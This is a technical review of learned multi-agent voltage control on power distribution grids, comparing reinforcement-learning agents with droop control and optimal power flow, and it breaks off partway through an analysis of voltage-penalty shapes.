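# Learned multi-agent control of power grids: interpretability, robustness and trust before deployment

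## How grid voltage is controlled and what learning agents add

Learned multi-agent control of a power grid means running many devices, such as solar inverters, batteries or line switches, with controllers that learned their behaviour by trial and error in a simulator. These controllers are usually neural networks, whereas a fixed rule is a control law that an engineer or standards body writes in advance. A common test case is controlling voltage on distribution networks, which carry power from substations to customers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, chose this problem because a lapse there does limited damage, whereas a lack of transparency and guarantees is unacceptable where a whole society's supply is at stake. In their simulations, some learned behaviour beat a conventional rule and some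 made matters worse, and they could offer only tentative explanations.

### Voltage on a feeder

A distribution network is usually shaped like a tree. Power enters at the substation and flows outward along lines called feeders. A bus is any point where lines, loads or generators connect and where instruments can measure voltage. Engineers state voltage in per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of its rated value, so 1.05 p.u. on a 120-volt service is 126 volts. In the United States, the standard ANSI C84.1 sets the normal range for residential service at 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., as Narang, Mahmud and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Issues Related to IEEE Std 1547-2018 Requirements* (2021). The standard allows voltage to reach roughly 0.92 or 1.06 p.u., but only infrequently.

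Voltage drops as current flows through a line, so on a feeder without solar panels it falls with distance from the substation, and it falls furthest when customers draw the most power. When rooftop panels produce more than the neighbourhood uses, the surplus flows back towards the substation and the voltage at the far end rises. *A Novel Asymmetric Distributed Voltage Regulation Scheme* (Sondharangalla, Moldovan and Ayyanar, 2026) models a real feeder in Arizona, with 1,737 loads and 766 solar inverters, where both problems occur. On July evenings, when the sun is going down and the air conditioners are still running, the voltage at some points drops below 0.95 of its nominal value. In March, with strong sun and little need for cooling, it rises above 1.05 at some points.

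Utilities have long corrected voltage with capacitor banks and with transformers that change their ratio in steps. These devices are slow, and many sit at the substation, far from where the voltage problems occur. Passing clouds, however, change solar output quickly. Šulc, Turitsyn and colleagues (2010) point out in *Options for Control of Reactive Power by Distributed Photovoltaic Generators* that a feeder with an acceptable voltage drop of 0.05 p.u. could switch to a rise of 0.05 p.u. and back as clouds cross it.

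The inverter, which turns a solar panel's direct current into alternating current, can respond within about one cycle of the alternating current. It controls voltage through reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth without doing net work when voltage and current alternate out of step. Injecting reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. The inverter does either by shifting the timing of its output current.

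### A worked example with two buses

Wang and colleagues reduce the physics to a single line joining two buses. Let the line have resistance r and reactance x (its opposition to changes in current). The customer at the far end draws active power pL and reactive power qL, and the panels there supply active power pPV and reactive power q. The voltage drop along the line is then approximately

[r(pL − pPV) + x(qL − q)] / v

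where v is the voltage at the far end. The power lost as heat, with the upstream voltage at 1.0, is

r[(pL − pPV)² + (qL − q)²].

For example, on a sunny midday with r = 0.06, x = 0.03, pL = 0.2, pPV = 1.2 and qL = 0.1, all in per unit, the far-end voltage is 1.057 + 0.03q if v on the right-hand side is treated as 1. When the inverter supplies no reactive power, the voltage is 1.057, which is above the limit.

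The inverter's rating limits how far it can lower the voltage. An inverter of rating s that is carrying active power p has at most √(s² − p²) left for reactive power. Wang and colleagues size each inverter 20% above the panels' peak output. Here the peak output is 1.2, so the rating is 1.44, which leaves √(1.44² − 1.2²), or about 0.80, for reactive power at peak.

| Reactive power q | Far-end voltage | Line loss | Significance |
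|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | 1.060 | 0.060 | Least possible loss |
| 0 | 1.057 | 0.061 | Inverter idle |
| −0.23 | 1.050 | 0.067 | Just inside the limit |
| −0.80 | 1.033 | 0.108 | Inverter at full capacity |
| −1.90 | 1.000 | 0.300 | Exactly nominal, out of reach |

Bringing the voltage within the limit therefore increases line loss by about a tenth, and this inverter cannot bring it to nominal. The loss is smallest when the inverter supplies exactly the reactive power the customer draws (q = qL), because none then travels along the line. The voltage is flat when q = (r/x)(pL − pPV) + qL, which at midday is a large negative number. Šulc and colleagues derive the same conflict for a feeder with many buses and conclude that balancing voltage against loss is a matter of engineering judgement.

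The severity depends on the line's r/x ratio, which is 2 in the example. The feeder that Šulc and colleagues simulate has a ratio of about 0.87, so keeping its voltage flat would require q of about −0.77, just within the inverter's limits.

The conflict also depends on the hour. In the evening, suppose the panels produce nothing and the customer draws pL = 0.8 and qL = 0.3. The voltage is now 0.943 + 0.03q, which is too low when q = 0. Injecting 0.23 raises it to 0.95 and cuts the loss from 0.044 to 0.039, because less of the customer's reactive power has to come from the substation. Raising q improves both voltage and loss until q reaches 0.3. Sondharangalla and colleagues report the same effect in a simulation of the Arizona feeder. At hour 18 of the July day, a standard voltage rule at the inverters raised the lowest voltage from 0.9315 to 0.9375 and reduced losses from 423 to 413 kilowatts.

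A single line is still a simplification, because real feeders carry three phases that influence one another. When Sondharangalla and colleagues had the inverters inject more reactive power an hour later, the voltage fell at 56 of the 8,098 nodes. They suspect that reactive power on one phase lowered the voltage on another.

### Droop control

The usual fixed rule for an inverter is droop control, also known as volt-var control. The inverter measures the voltage at its own terminals and reads off a reactive-power setting from a curve. *Two-Stage Bidirectional Inverter Equivalent Circuit Model for Distribution Grid Steady-State Analysis* (2025) defines the curve by four corner voltages, V1 to V4. With Q as the largest reactive power the rule permits in either direction, it runs as follows:

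- at or below V1, inject Q;
- between V1 and V2, inject Q(V2 − v)/(V2 − V1), which shrinks to zero as the voltage recovers;
- between V2 and V3, the deadband, do nothing;
- between V3 and V4, absorb Q(v − V3)/(V4 − V3);
- at or above V4, absorb Q.

Some studies drop the deadband, so the middle of the curve is a straight line through the reference voltage and the rule amounts to a slope multiplied by the voltage error. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025) uses this form and computes each new setting from the voltage one second earlier.

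That feedback matters because the inverter's setting changes the voltage it measures next. Suppose the inverter in the midday example follows a droop curve with V3 at 1.02, V4 at 1.08 and Q at 0.44 of its rating. At the first reading of 1.057, it absorbs about 0.39, which lowers the voltage to 1.045. At that voltage the curve sets absorption at only 0.27, and after a few more rounds the system settles at 1.048 with the inverter absorbing 0.30. The rule keeps the voltage within the limit using only a local voltmeter. The inverter absorbs somewhat more than the 0.23 required, because a curve fixed in advance contains no information about this particular line. A much steeper slope would make successive corrections overshoot.

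The figure of 0.44 comes from IEEE 1547-2018, the interconnection standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It is close to the share of an inverter's rating left for reactive power when real power takes up 90% of the rating, since √(1 − 0.9²) is about 0.44. The 2003 edition prohibited small generators from regulating voltage, a 2014 amendment permitted it, and the 2018 edition requires every new device to be capable of it, though not to do it. According to NRECA's *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018 Standard and Its Impacts on Cooperatives* (2019), devices start at unity power factor, which means no reactive power, and the grid operator decides whether to switch the droop curve on. PPL Electric's *Volt/VAR Curve & Ride-Through Settings Guidelines* make the curve the default for all inverters and tailor it to each one's size, location and voltage history, whereas Narang and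 colleagues found in 2021 that most utilities that used these functions chose one profile for a whole territory. IEEE (2026) still listed the 2018 edition as current in April, but a revision is under way, and IEEE's *Project Authorization Requests (PARs)* (2026) lists its authorisation as expiring on 31 December 2026.

According to Narang and colleagues, the standard requires a device in droop mode to deliver the reactive power set by the curve, even if it must reduce its solar output. The research simulators use a different rule, which affects how closely they match practice. Their formula, √(s² − p²), puts solar output first and limits reactive power to the remaining capacity.

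### Optimal power flow

Optimal power flow (OPF) does the same task centrally, using a full model of the network to calculate the best setting for every inverter at once. The version that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark minimises the active power drawn from the main grid, which for given loads and sunshine is equivalent to minimising total line loss. The solution must satisfy the power-flow equations at every bus, keep each inverter's reactive power within √(s² − p²), and keep every voltage between its limits. In the midday example, OPF would select exactly q = −0.23, which brings the voltage to its 1.05 limit without unnecessary loss.

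The solver needs complete information: how the buses connect, the resistance and reactance of each line, and the present load and solar output everywhere. Errors in the model carry over into the settings. The calculation also takes time, and fast-moving clouds can make the result out of date. Sometimes no solution exists. If the inverter in the example had a rating of only 1.2, the panels would use all of it at midday, the voltage would stay at 1.057, and the solver would have to relax the voltage limit.

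Local control may provide much of the benefit of central calculation. In earlier work that Šulc and colleagues describe, each inverter supplied the reactive power its own customer was drawing, and this achieved almost 80% of the loss savings of the full optimisation on a realistic circuit. However, such a rule does not correct high voltage. In the midday example, it sets q to 0.1 and leaves the voltage at 1.060.

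### The learning problem

Learning agents occupy a position between these two methods. Each inverter acts quickly on limited readings, as under droop control, but the mapping from readings to settings comes from training on the condition of the whole network, which is also what OPF optimises. Researchers call the mapping a policy. The simplest setting for learning one is a Markov decision process, in which a single agent receives the full state of a system, takes an action, collects a numerical reward and moves to a new state with some probability. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward by trial and error. If a neural network with parameters θ represents the policy and J(θ) is the expected total reward, a policy-gradient method repeats the update

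θ ← θ + η∇J(θ),

where the small number η sets the step size. Actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

A feeder does not fit this description, because no single inverter observes the full state and the voltage at one bus depends on what happens at all the others. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives these reasons for using a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Dec-POMDP, several agents, each with an incomplete and possibly noisy view, act at the same time on one shared system and receive one common reward. Its formal definition is the tuple ⟨I, S, A, O, T, r, Ω, ρ, γ⟩.

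| Symbol | General meaning | In voltage control |
|---|---|---|
| I | The agents | The solar inverters |
| S | Possible states | Loads, solar output, voltages and the last reactive-power settings across the network |
| A | Joint actions, one part per agent | The reactive-power settings of all inverters |
| O | Joint observations, one part per agent | The readings available to each inverter |
| T(s, a, s′) | Probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | The power-flow equations plus random changes in load |
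| r(s, a) | The common reward | A score for voltage and reactive power |
| Ω | Probability of each observation | Sensor error |
| ρ | Distribution of starting states | Random days and initial settings |
| γ | Discount on later rewards | 0.99 per step in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues |

The aim is to find a joint policy π, with one policy per agent, that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ. With three-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a reward five hours ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Each agent's policy may use its recent observations, which partly makes up for what it cannot measure.

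Wang and colleagues fill in this scheme as follows. They divide the network into regions, and every inverter receives the loads, solar output and voltages of its own region. Its action is a number a between −c and c, where c is 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the network, and the resulting reactive power is

q = a√(s² − p²).

The action is thus a share of whatever capacity the inverter has left at that moment. In the midday example, a = −0.29 would bring the voltage to 1.05. The reward is

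r = −(1/N) Σ ℓ(vᵢ) − α(1/n) Σ |qₖ|.

N is the number of buses and n the number of inverters. The voltage penalty ℓ grows as the voltage moves away from nominal, and its exact shape matters a good deal. The weight α, set at 0.1, determines the trade-off between using less reactive power and keeping the voltage closer to nominal. If an action overloads the network, the simulator ends the episode with a reward of −200.

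This formula penalizes voltage violations but does not forbid them. OPF rejects any setting that breaks a limit if another setting is feasible, while a policy trained on this reward can still choose one that breaks it. The formula also uses reactive power as a stand-in for line loss that is easy to compute but sometimes misleading. On the evening feeder above, injecting 0.23 reduced the loss, yet the formula penalizes it. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a newer benchmark with twelve agents on a 141-bus feeder, instead uses the negative of the actual line loss as the shared reward, and the agents are also meant to keep voltage between 0.94 and 1.06. They run batteries and flexible loads as well as solar inverters.

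Agents can also be given more actions to choose from. In *Fully Decentralized Reinforcement Learning-based Control of Photovoltaics in Distribution Grids*, El Helou, Kalathil and Xie (2020) let each agent hold back solar power as well as adjust reactive power, and rewarded both steady voltage and solar production. The trained agents held back some solar power when reactive power could not prevent overvoltage. The two-bus formula helps explain this, since holding back one unit of solar power lowers the voltage twice as much as absorbing one unit of reactive power when r is twice x.

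### Central training, local execution

Each agent could in principle train alone, but *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) describes how home-battery agents trained separately tend to learn to charge or discharge more than the network needs, because neighbouring loads also affect the voltage at each house. Agents that learn at the same time but independently have a further difficulty, because each agent's environment includes the other agents and keeps changing as they learn.

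The common remedy is central training with local execution. During training, a computer pools the observations of all agents. In many algorithms, a second neural network, the critic, uses these observations and all the agents' actions to estimate future reward, and this estimate guides the updates to each agent's policy. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each inverter runs only its own policy on its own readings.

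In the simulator built by Wang and colleagues, each training step begins with the next three minutes of load and solar data. The program solves the power-flow equations for the voltage at every bus and splits the result into regional observations for the agents. The agents return their settings, and the program computes the common reward. This cycle repeats for 240 steps, or half a day of simulated time. The networks range from 33 buses with 6 agents to 322 buses with 38 agents, and a training run takes between two and a half and four hours.

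Agents described as "local" differ in how much of the network they observe. The agents of El Helou and colleagues act on measurements at their own bus without any communication, much like a droop controller. Those of Wang and colleagues receive readings from a whole region, which the network's owner has to collect and send to them. Any comparison between these regional agents and droop control therefore partly reflects the difference in information.

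Wang and colleagues also describe the approach as model-free, meaning that it needs no exact model of the grid. The trained policy contains no line data, but training it still requires a model. El Helou and colleagues note that learning directly on a live grid may not be feasible, and a simulator needs some model of the network to calculate the effect of each action. OPF needs a model during operation, while the learned approach needs one beforehand. If the simulated feeder differs from the real one, the policy will already contain that error when it is deployed.

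### Switching lines and busbars

Other learned agents work on the high-voltage transmission grid, where the usual problem is an overloaded line. Operators can relieve it by redispatch, which means paying some generators to produce more and others less. It is cheaper to reroute the power by changing the layout of the network. An operator can do this by disconnecting a line, or by splitting a substation, which means moving some of its connections from one busbar (the metal conductor that joins them) to another.

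Choosing a grid layout is hard because the number of possible layouts grows very rapidly with the size of the grid. AIhub's *The power of collaboration* (2023) describes a system, built by Erica van der Sar and colleagues, that divides this choice among several agents. One agent decides whether the grid needs any action, a second selects the substation, and a separate agent for each substation assigns its connections to busbars. On a small simulated grid, versions with central training scored higher and learned more stably than versions whose agents learned independently.

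## What happened when learned controllers were compared with fixed rules

In 2021, Wang and colleagues compared learned agents with droop control and optimal power flow (OPF) on three networks that researchers still use to test new methods. Droop control kept voltages within limits more often than any learned controller, although some learned controllers wasted less power. Learning methods have improved since, so these figures are a poor guide to how well learned controllers perform now. The finding that has lasted is that the agents helped on some days and did harm on others.

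### The 2021 experiment

Wang and colleagues adapted the two smaller networks from standard test cases. They built the largest from a long medium-voltage line and three low-voltage areas, one rural, one semi-urban and one urban.

| Network | Voltage levels (kV) | Loads | Regions | Inverters (agents) | Peak load (MW) | Peak solar (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 12.66 | 32 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 8.75 |
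| 141 buses | 12.5 | 84 | 9 | 22 | 20 | 80 |
| 322 buses | 110, 20 and 0.4 | 337 | 22 | 38 | 1.5 | 3.75 |

Peak solar output is two and a half to four times peak load, so every network has a serious overvoltage problem on sunny days. The loads come from three years of readings for 232 Portuguese consumers, and the solar output comes from the Belgian grid operator's records for ten regions in and around Belgium. Wang and colleagues interpolated both to three-minute steps from coarser readings (15 minutes apart for the loads). They added random noise, but the data still omit any swing in sunshine that began and ended between two readings. Such fast swings are one of the reasons they give for preferring learned control to OPF.

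The agents were trained with seven algorithms. MADDPG uses a central critic, and MATD3 adds a second critic to reduce overestimates of future reward. COMA and SQDDPG also estimate how much each agent contributed to the common reward. IDDPG and IPPO train each agent without a central critic, while MAPPO adds one to IPPO. IPPO and MAPPO both limit how far a policy can change in one update. In every case, all the agents on a grid share a single policy network, and an identification number in its input distinguishes one inverter from another.

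Each algorithm was trained separately with three voltage penalties. The L1 penalty is the distance of the voltage from nominal, the L2 penalty is the square of that distance, and the "bowl" penalty is shallow within the voltage limits and steep outside them. Seven algorithms, three penalties and three networks make 63 combinations, each trained with five random seeds, for a total of 315 training runs.

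The main measure is the controllable rate, the share of time steps in which every bus voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. It is strict, since one bus out of 322 is enough to fail a step. The other measure is line loss, averaged over time steps. For the final results, Wang and colleagues ran each learned controller on 10 randomly chosen episodes and the conventional methods on 100.

### Voltages held and power lost

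The table gives the controllable rate in per cent, then the line loss. The paper's tables give no unit for loss, but the size of the networks suggests megawatts.

| Controller | 33 buses | 141 buses | 322 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 70.6 / 0.069 | 37.9 / 0.956 | 32.1 / 0.038 |
| Droop control | 100.0 / 0.082 | 100.0 / 1.519 | 99.4 / 0.061 |
| OPF | 100.0 / 0.056 | 100.0 / 0.819 | 86.8 / 0.057 |
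| Learned, highest controllable rate | 97.0 / 0.105 (COMA, L1) | 96.0 / 1.757 (SQDDPG, L1) | 77.7 / 0.070 (MADDPG, L1) |
| MADDPG, bowl | 89.0 / 0.073 | 91.6 / 1.350 | 67.7 / 0.065 |
| MAPPO, L1 | 68.2 / 0.154 | 74.6 / 1.465 | 40.0 / 0.102 |

None of the 63 combinations held voltages as reliably as droop control. The three that came closest each used a different algorithm, and all three lost more power than droop control did.

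Learned controllers had lower losses than droop control in 13 of the 21 combinations on 33 buses, 14 on 141 buses and 2 on 322 buses. The usual example is MADDPG with the bowl penalty on 141 buses, whose loss was 1.350, 11% lower than droop control's 1.519. But at least one bus was outside its limits in 8.4% of time steps.

That saving is less impressive compared with the other results. With no control, the same network lost only 0.956, because idle inverters send no reactive power along the lines. A controller can therefore beat droop control on loss simply by using less reactive power. MATD3 with the L2 penalty lost 0.954, almost the same as no control, and kept every bus within limits only 63.9% of the time. OPF kept every voltage within limits and lost 0.819, so MADDPG with the bowl penalty achieved about a quarter of OPF's saving over droop control.

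Droop control lost so much power because it held voltages much closer to nominal than the limits require. On the 141-bus network, its average deviation from nominal was 0.009 p.u., compared with 0.021 for OPF, which lets voltage drift towards a limit when that saves power. Wang and colleagues removed the deadband from the droop curve for simplicity, so their inverters responded to every small deviation. A deadband might have narrowed the gap in power loss, but measuring by how much would require running the test.

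On the 322-bus network, OPF kept every bus within the voltage limits in only 86.8% of time steps. Droop control did so in 99.4%, so suitable settings nearly always existed and the solver was failing to find them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the computational burden of such a large network was the cause. The controllable rate also does not show how many buses were outside the limits at each failure. OPF had an average of 5.0% of all bus voltages outside the limits, but its failures occurred in only 13.2% of steps, so a typical failure affected more than a third of the network. The best learned controller failed in 22.3% of steps but had only 2.3% of bus voltages outside the limits, or about a tenth of the buses at each failure. A utility might well prefer these more frequent but smaller failures, even though the controllable rate ranks the learned controller lower.

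On the 33-bus network, MAPPO with the L1 penalty did worse than no control at all, at 68.2% against 70.6%. With only ten test episodes, a gap that small could be chance. The loss more than doubled, from 0.069 to 0.154, which is harder to attribute to chance. Without control, 5.1% of bus voltages on this network were too low and 1.2% were too high. Under MAPPO, almost none were too low and 4.5% were too high. The agents seem to have learned to inject reactive power at most hours, which corrects low voltages in the evening but worsens high voltages at midday. Every IPPO and MAPPO result on all three networks shows the same shift from low voltages to high ones.

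### What the agents did on particular days

Wang and colleagues also plotted one summer day and one winter day on each network. Some plots show the voltage and reactive power at a single bus that is hard to control, and others show the voltages at all buses.

On the 33-bus network, the single bus was number 18, at the far end of the main feeder. MADDPG with the bowl penalty kept its voltage within limits on both days. Much like droop control, MADDPG absorbed reactive power when solar output pushed the voltage up, although it learned this response in training rather than being programmed with it. Its losses fell between those of droop control and OPF. The agents' regional readings may partly explain why losses were lower than under droop control.

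However, the plots of all buses on the same network show that some left the permitted range between 18:00 and midnight on the summer day, although bus 18 did not. Some buses on the 141-bus network also left the range, including the one that Wang and colleagues singled out, which was outside its limits from 20:00 to 22:00. Droop control and OPF kept every bus on both networks within limits throughout. The inverters had enough capacity, because the simulation lets them supply reactive power after dark, when the panels use none of their rating. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents had mostly learned to deal with strong sun, which was more common in training. On average, the controller in this case study left 4.3% of bus voltages on the 141-bus network too low and 1.4% too high, which is consistent with that explanation.

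The strangest case is the winter day on 322 buses. Every voltage was already within limits without any control, so the inverters could have stayed idle. Instead, the agents pushed the voltage at the chosen bus down close to the lower limit. No limit was broken, but this wasted power and left too little margin for a further drop in voltage from some other cause. Wang and colleagues call the behaviour "so strange" in their appendix and leave its cause to future work, though in the main text they suggest a possible cause, relative overgeneralisation, in which agents settle on actions that are safe with any partner and miss a better joint action.

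MADDPG with the L2 penalty wasted power on a day that needed no action. Its average power loss on this network was still lower than droop control's (0.053 against 0.061), so an engineer who saw only the averages would not suspect the problem.

Departing from the rule was sometimes harmless. On the winter day in the 141-bus network, the agents injected more reactive power than the conventional methods did, yet all voltages stayed within limits and power loss was lower than under droop control. An observer who knew only that the agents were departing from the rule could not have distinguished this day from the one in the 322-bus network.

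Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents can learn the features of droop control but do not significantly outperform it, and sometimes do worse. They see much room for improvement in performance, robustness and interpretability, and write that industry needs algorithms it can interpret and trust. They propose building in engineering knowledge, such as the layout of the network or an inner droop loop, which could also ensure a minimum level of performance. They call the behaviour inexplicable because specialists could not explain it by looking at plots of voltage and power. They did not test whether methods for explaining trained networks could do better.

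### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison was unequal in several ways, and not all of them favour the same side.

Wang and colleagues point out that droop control relies on a fast inner loop in the inverter, so it corrects the voltage far more often than once per three-minute step. A learned agent chooses one setting per step and holds it while loads and sunshine change. Real inverters have this fast loop too, so droop control's advantage is real, but it reflects how often the controller acts as well as how good the rule is. The cap on the learned agents' actions also kept them from using all of the inverter's remaining capacity, whereas the paper's formulas for droop control and OPF allow all of it.

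Other choices put droop control at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning algorithms with a grid search, but they warn that the slope they used for droop control may not be optimal. Each "highest" figure in the table is also the best of 21 learned results, each measured on only ten episodes, so it is likely to be somewhat inflated by luck.

The small number of episodes matters most for the losses. On 141 buses, droop control's average loss of 1.519 has a standard deviation of 1.335 across its 100 episodes, because losses differ so much between dark winter days and bright summer days. The uncertainty in the average is therefore about 0.13, while the gap to MADDPG with the bowl penalty is 0.17. A few more mild days among the learned controller's ten episodes could produce such a gap on their own. The reported spread for the learned controller is only 0.088, a fifteenth of droop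 control's. Both spreads should reflect the same variety of weather, so they probably measure different things, and a reader cannot use them to test the gap properly. Running every controller on the same days would have settled whether the weather explains the gap.

The case studies are weaker statistical evidence. They cover only two days per network, and the contrast between bus 18 and its neighbours shows how much a plot of a single bus can hide. The main text gives MADDPG with the bowl penalty as the learned controller for all the tests, but according to the appendix, the 141-bus plots come from MATD3 with the bowl penalty and the 322-bus plots from MADDPG with the L2 penalty. These two controllers kept all voltages under control in 81.3% and 67.3% of steps respectively, and neither had the highest controllable rate on its network. The plots therefore show that trained agents can behave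 in these ways, but not how often they do or whether the best of them would.

Differences in software may also have affected the comparison. According to Wang and colleagues' code page, the droop and OPF results come from Matlab programs, while the agents trained in a Python simulator. Two programs that solve the same power-flow equations should agree closely. However, on 15 March 2024 the team corrected an error in how the code assigned solar power to the buses that have agents. In the notice, the team doesn't say when the error entered the code or how large its effect was. If the error was already there in 2021 and affected only the simulator, the learned agents were working on a slightly different network from the one used for droop control.

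Droop control's lead in holding voltages is too large and consistent for most of these objections to overturn, especially on the 322-bus network, where it exceeds 20 percentage points. The evidence that learned controllers use less power than droop control is much weaker, because it depends on an untuned droop curve and the difference could be due to chance.

### Later results on the same networks

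Other groups have since confirmed the results for learned controllers and improved on them. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (Qu, Ma and Wu, 2024) reports training MADDPG again on all three networks, with controllable rates of about 92%, 90% and 75%. These are close to the 92.0%, 92.3% and 77.7% that Wang and colleagues reported for MADDPG with the L1 penalty. Both studies used the same simulator, so the agreement shows that the training results are repeatable, but an error in the simulator would affect both sets of figures. The paper appeared about two months after the correction of March 2024, so its experiments may well have been run before the correction.

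Their own method treats the voltage limits as a constraint and adjusts the weight on that constraint during training. It reached about 100%, 100% and 90%, so learned control matched the 2021 voltage results of droop control on the two smaller networks. On 33 buses, it used slightly more reactive power than the older learned methods. They also cite a 2023 method by Shi and colleagues, which adds a safety layer to the agents and reached 95%, 95% and 85%.

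The largest network, with 322 buses, remained difficult, and results there varied widely between training runs. Qu and colleagues suggest that keeping every bus within voltage limits at every step may be infeasible on that network. This is doubtful, because in the 2021 results droop control, a fixed rule that uses local voltage measurements, did so in 99.4% of steps with the same inverters. Qu and colleagues compared their method only with other learning algorithms, so they did not check the 2021 figures for droop control or OPF.

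Much of the work on this benchmark aims to improve on earlier learning algorithms. In *Stabilizing Voltage in Power Distribution Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Transformer*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022) changed the agents' neural network to account for how the buses connect, and report consistent gains over the algorithms they started from. *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024) compares its method with strengthened versions of standard learning methods on the two larger networks. Improvements over earlier learning algorithms do not show whether a utility should replace the rule it already has.

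### Comparisons on other networks

More recent studies have compared learned controllers with droop rules on different networks and devices. The most careful is *PowerZooJax*, co-supervised by Jianhong Wang, the first author of the 2021 study. It fixes the main statistical weakness of the earlier work by running every controller on the same 150 episodes and comparing the results pair by pair. Its 141-bus feeder lost 0.1974 MW with agents trained with IPPO, 0.2031 MW with droop control and 0.2052 MW with idle devices. These differences are small, but differences this large would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand times. With the permitted voltage range narrowed to between 0.96 and 1.04 p.u., violations occurred in 4.9 of 48 steps with the IPPO agents, 6.0 with droop control and 8.7 with idle devices.

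This is better evidence for a learned advantage over droop control than anything in the 2021 tables, but the task was easier in an important way because it lacked the midday conflict between voltage and loss. The voltage never rose above nominal in any test, even when the researchers doubled the solar capacity, so only low voltage could occur. The agents also saw a summary of voltages across the whole feeder. Their batteries and flexible loads do not seem to explain the result, since the savings came mainly from coordinating reactive power.

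The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the choice between learning and a fixed rule. IPPO performed poorly in 2021 but came first in this comparison. A version of IPPO with an explicit safety constraint lost 0.2051 MW, which was significantly worse than droop control and no better than leaving the devices idle. A good result for one learned controller is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the two differ only in how training handles the safety limits.

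In another *PowerZooJax* task, a single learned controller managed six flexible loads on a 33-bus feeder. It cut line losses by 34%, compared with less than 1% for droop control, and nearly eliminated voltage violations. It did so by curtailing about 17 MWh of customer demand a day and postponing another 11 MWh, in order to save roughly 1 MWh of losses. Droop control curtailed less than 1 MWh and postponed less than 1 MWh. The reward counted only line losses and did not penalize unserved demand. No utility would accept so much unserved demand for so small a saving, but a table of losses and voltages would not reveal the problem.

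Learned and fixed-rule controllers performed almost equally when controlling electric vehicles. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) compares a single learned agent with a droop rule that has a deadband and adjusts both active and reactive power. Under mild loading, average voltage was too low for 13 hours without control and for 6 hours with either controller. When the vehicles' own constraints applied, the learned agent had 12 such hours and droop control had 11. Under heavy loading, every method had 17, the same as no control, presumably because the vehicles could not supply enough power to make a difference. The learned agent therefore showed no visible advantage over a fuller droop rule than the one from 2021, at least in this one setting.

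Two other studies compare learning with optimisation. *OpenG2G* (2026) simulates data centres that support the local voltage by changing how many requests their AI models process at a time. Droop control, a learned controller and an optimiser that corrects itself from live measurements all reduced violations substantially, and the optimiser reduced them most. In *Data-driven Linearization of Operational Dynamics of Soft Open Points* (2026), an agent learned to run an electronic link between feeders and scored below an OPF reference on test cases. The conventional OPF program at first failed to converge so often that the researchers abandoned the run, but a simplified model of the device fixed this. The OPF failures on 322 buses in 2021 may also have come from how the problem was formulated for the solver. If so, the 86.8% understates what central optimisation can do on that network.

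## Why learning agents depart from the rule, and the case for correcting them in training

Not every departure from droop control by a learned controller is a fault, but many researchers treat the harmful ones as defects with identifiable causes that better training can remove. Six possible causes appear in the literature. Wang and colleagues tested some of them in their 2021 experiment and only conjectured others.

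| Possible cause | Remedy | Status in the 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| The reward counts reactive power, which droop control ignores | None if the saving is intended, otherwise a better reward | Part of the design, never varied |
| Shape of the voltage penalty | A different shape, or a constraint | Tested |
| Relative overgeneralisation | Optimistic learning | Conjectured |
| Some conditions are rare in training | More training on those conditions | Conjectured |
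| Partners keep changing, and the shared reward hides who helped | A central critic, estimates of each agent's contribution | Tested indirectly, by comparing algorithms |
| One network serves unlike devices and seasons | Separate networks | Conjectured for seasons |

### A different objective

Droop control reacts only to voltage, while the agents' reward also includes a penalty for using reactive power. An agent that lets the voltage drift a little to use less reactive power is therefore behaving as its designers intended. On the 141-bus network, MADDPG with the bowl penalty had an average voltage deviation of 0.020 p.u., almost the same as OPF, so this departure from the rule looks like an intended improvement.

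Qu and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it from the training of their own method. The agents then used clearly more reactive power and, on the two larger networks, kept voltages within limits less often. Limiting reactive power and keeping voltages within limits therefore do not always conflict. The designer decides how much weight each aim gets. *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, for example, mainly aims for lower losses on the 141-bus network and for more reliable voltage on the 322-bus network.

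The objective does not explain the agents' strange behavior on the winter day in the 322-bus network. At the bus shown in the plots, they used reactive power to push the voltage away from nominal, which makes both terms of the reward worse. Unless voltages elsewhere improved enough to outweigh this, the agents had failed to learn the behavior that the reward favors.

### The shape of the voltage penalty

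Let d be the distance of a bus voltage from 1.0 p.u. The three penalties in the 2021 experiment are:

- L1: d
- L2: d²
- bowl: 0.04 − 0.01 N(v) when d is at most 0.05, and 2d − 0.095 when d is larger

N(v) is the density of a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Within the limits, the bowl penalty is close to 2d². The slope of the penalty determines how much an agent gains from a small correction.

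| Penalty | Slope at d = 0.02 | Slope at d = 0.05, just inside the limit | Slope at d = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Bowl | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2 |

The two-bus line from the first section shows the effect of these slopes. At midday its far-end voltage is 1.057 + 0.03q, so absorbing one more unit of reactive power reduces the voltage penalty by 0.03 times its slope and adds a reactive-power penalty of α. The benchmark's α of 0.1 applies to whole networks, so this example uses α = 0.006 for a single line.

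- With L1, the benefit is 0.03 at every voltage above nominal. This always exceeds the charge, so the inverter absorbs all it can (0.80). The voltage falls to 1.033 and the line loss rises to 0.108.
- With L2, the benefit at 1.057 is only 0.0034, so the inverter stays idle and the voltage remains above the limit.
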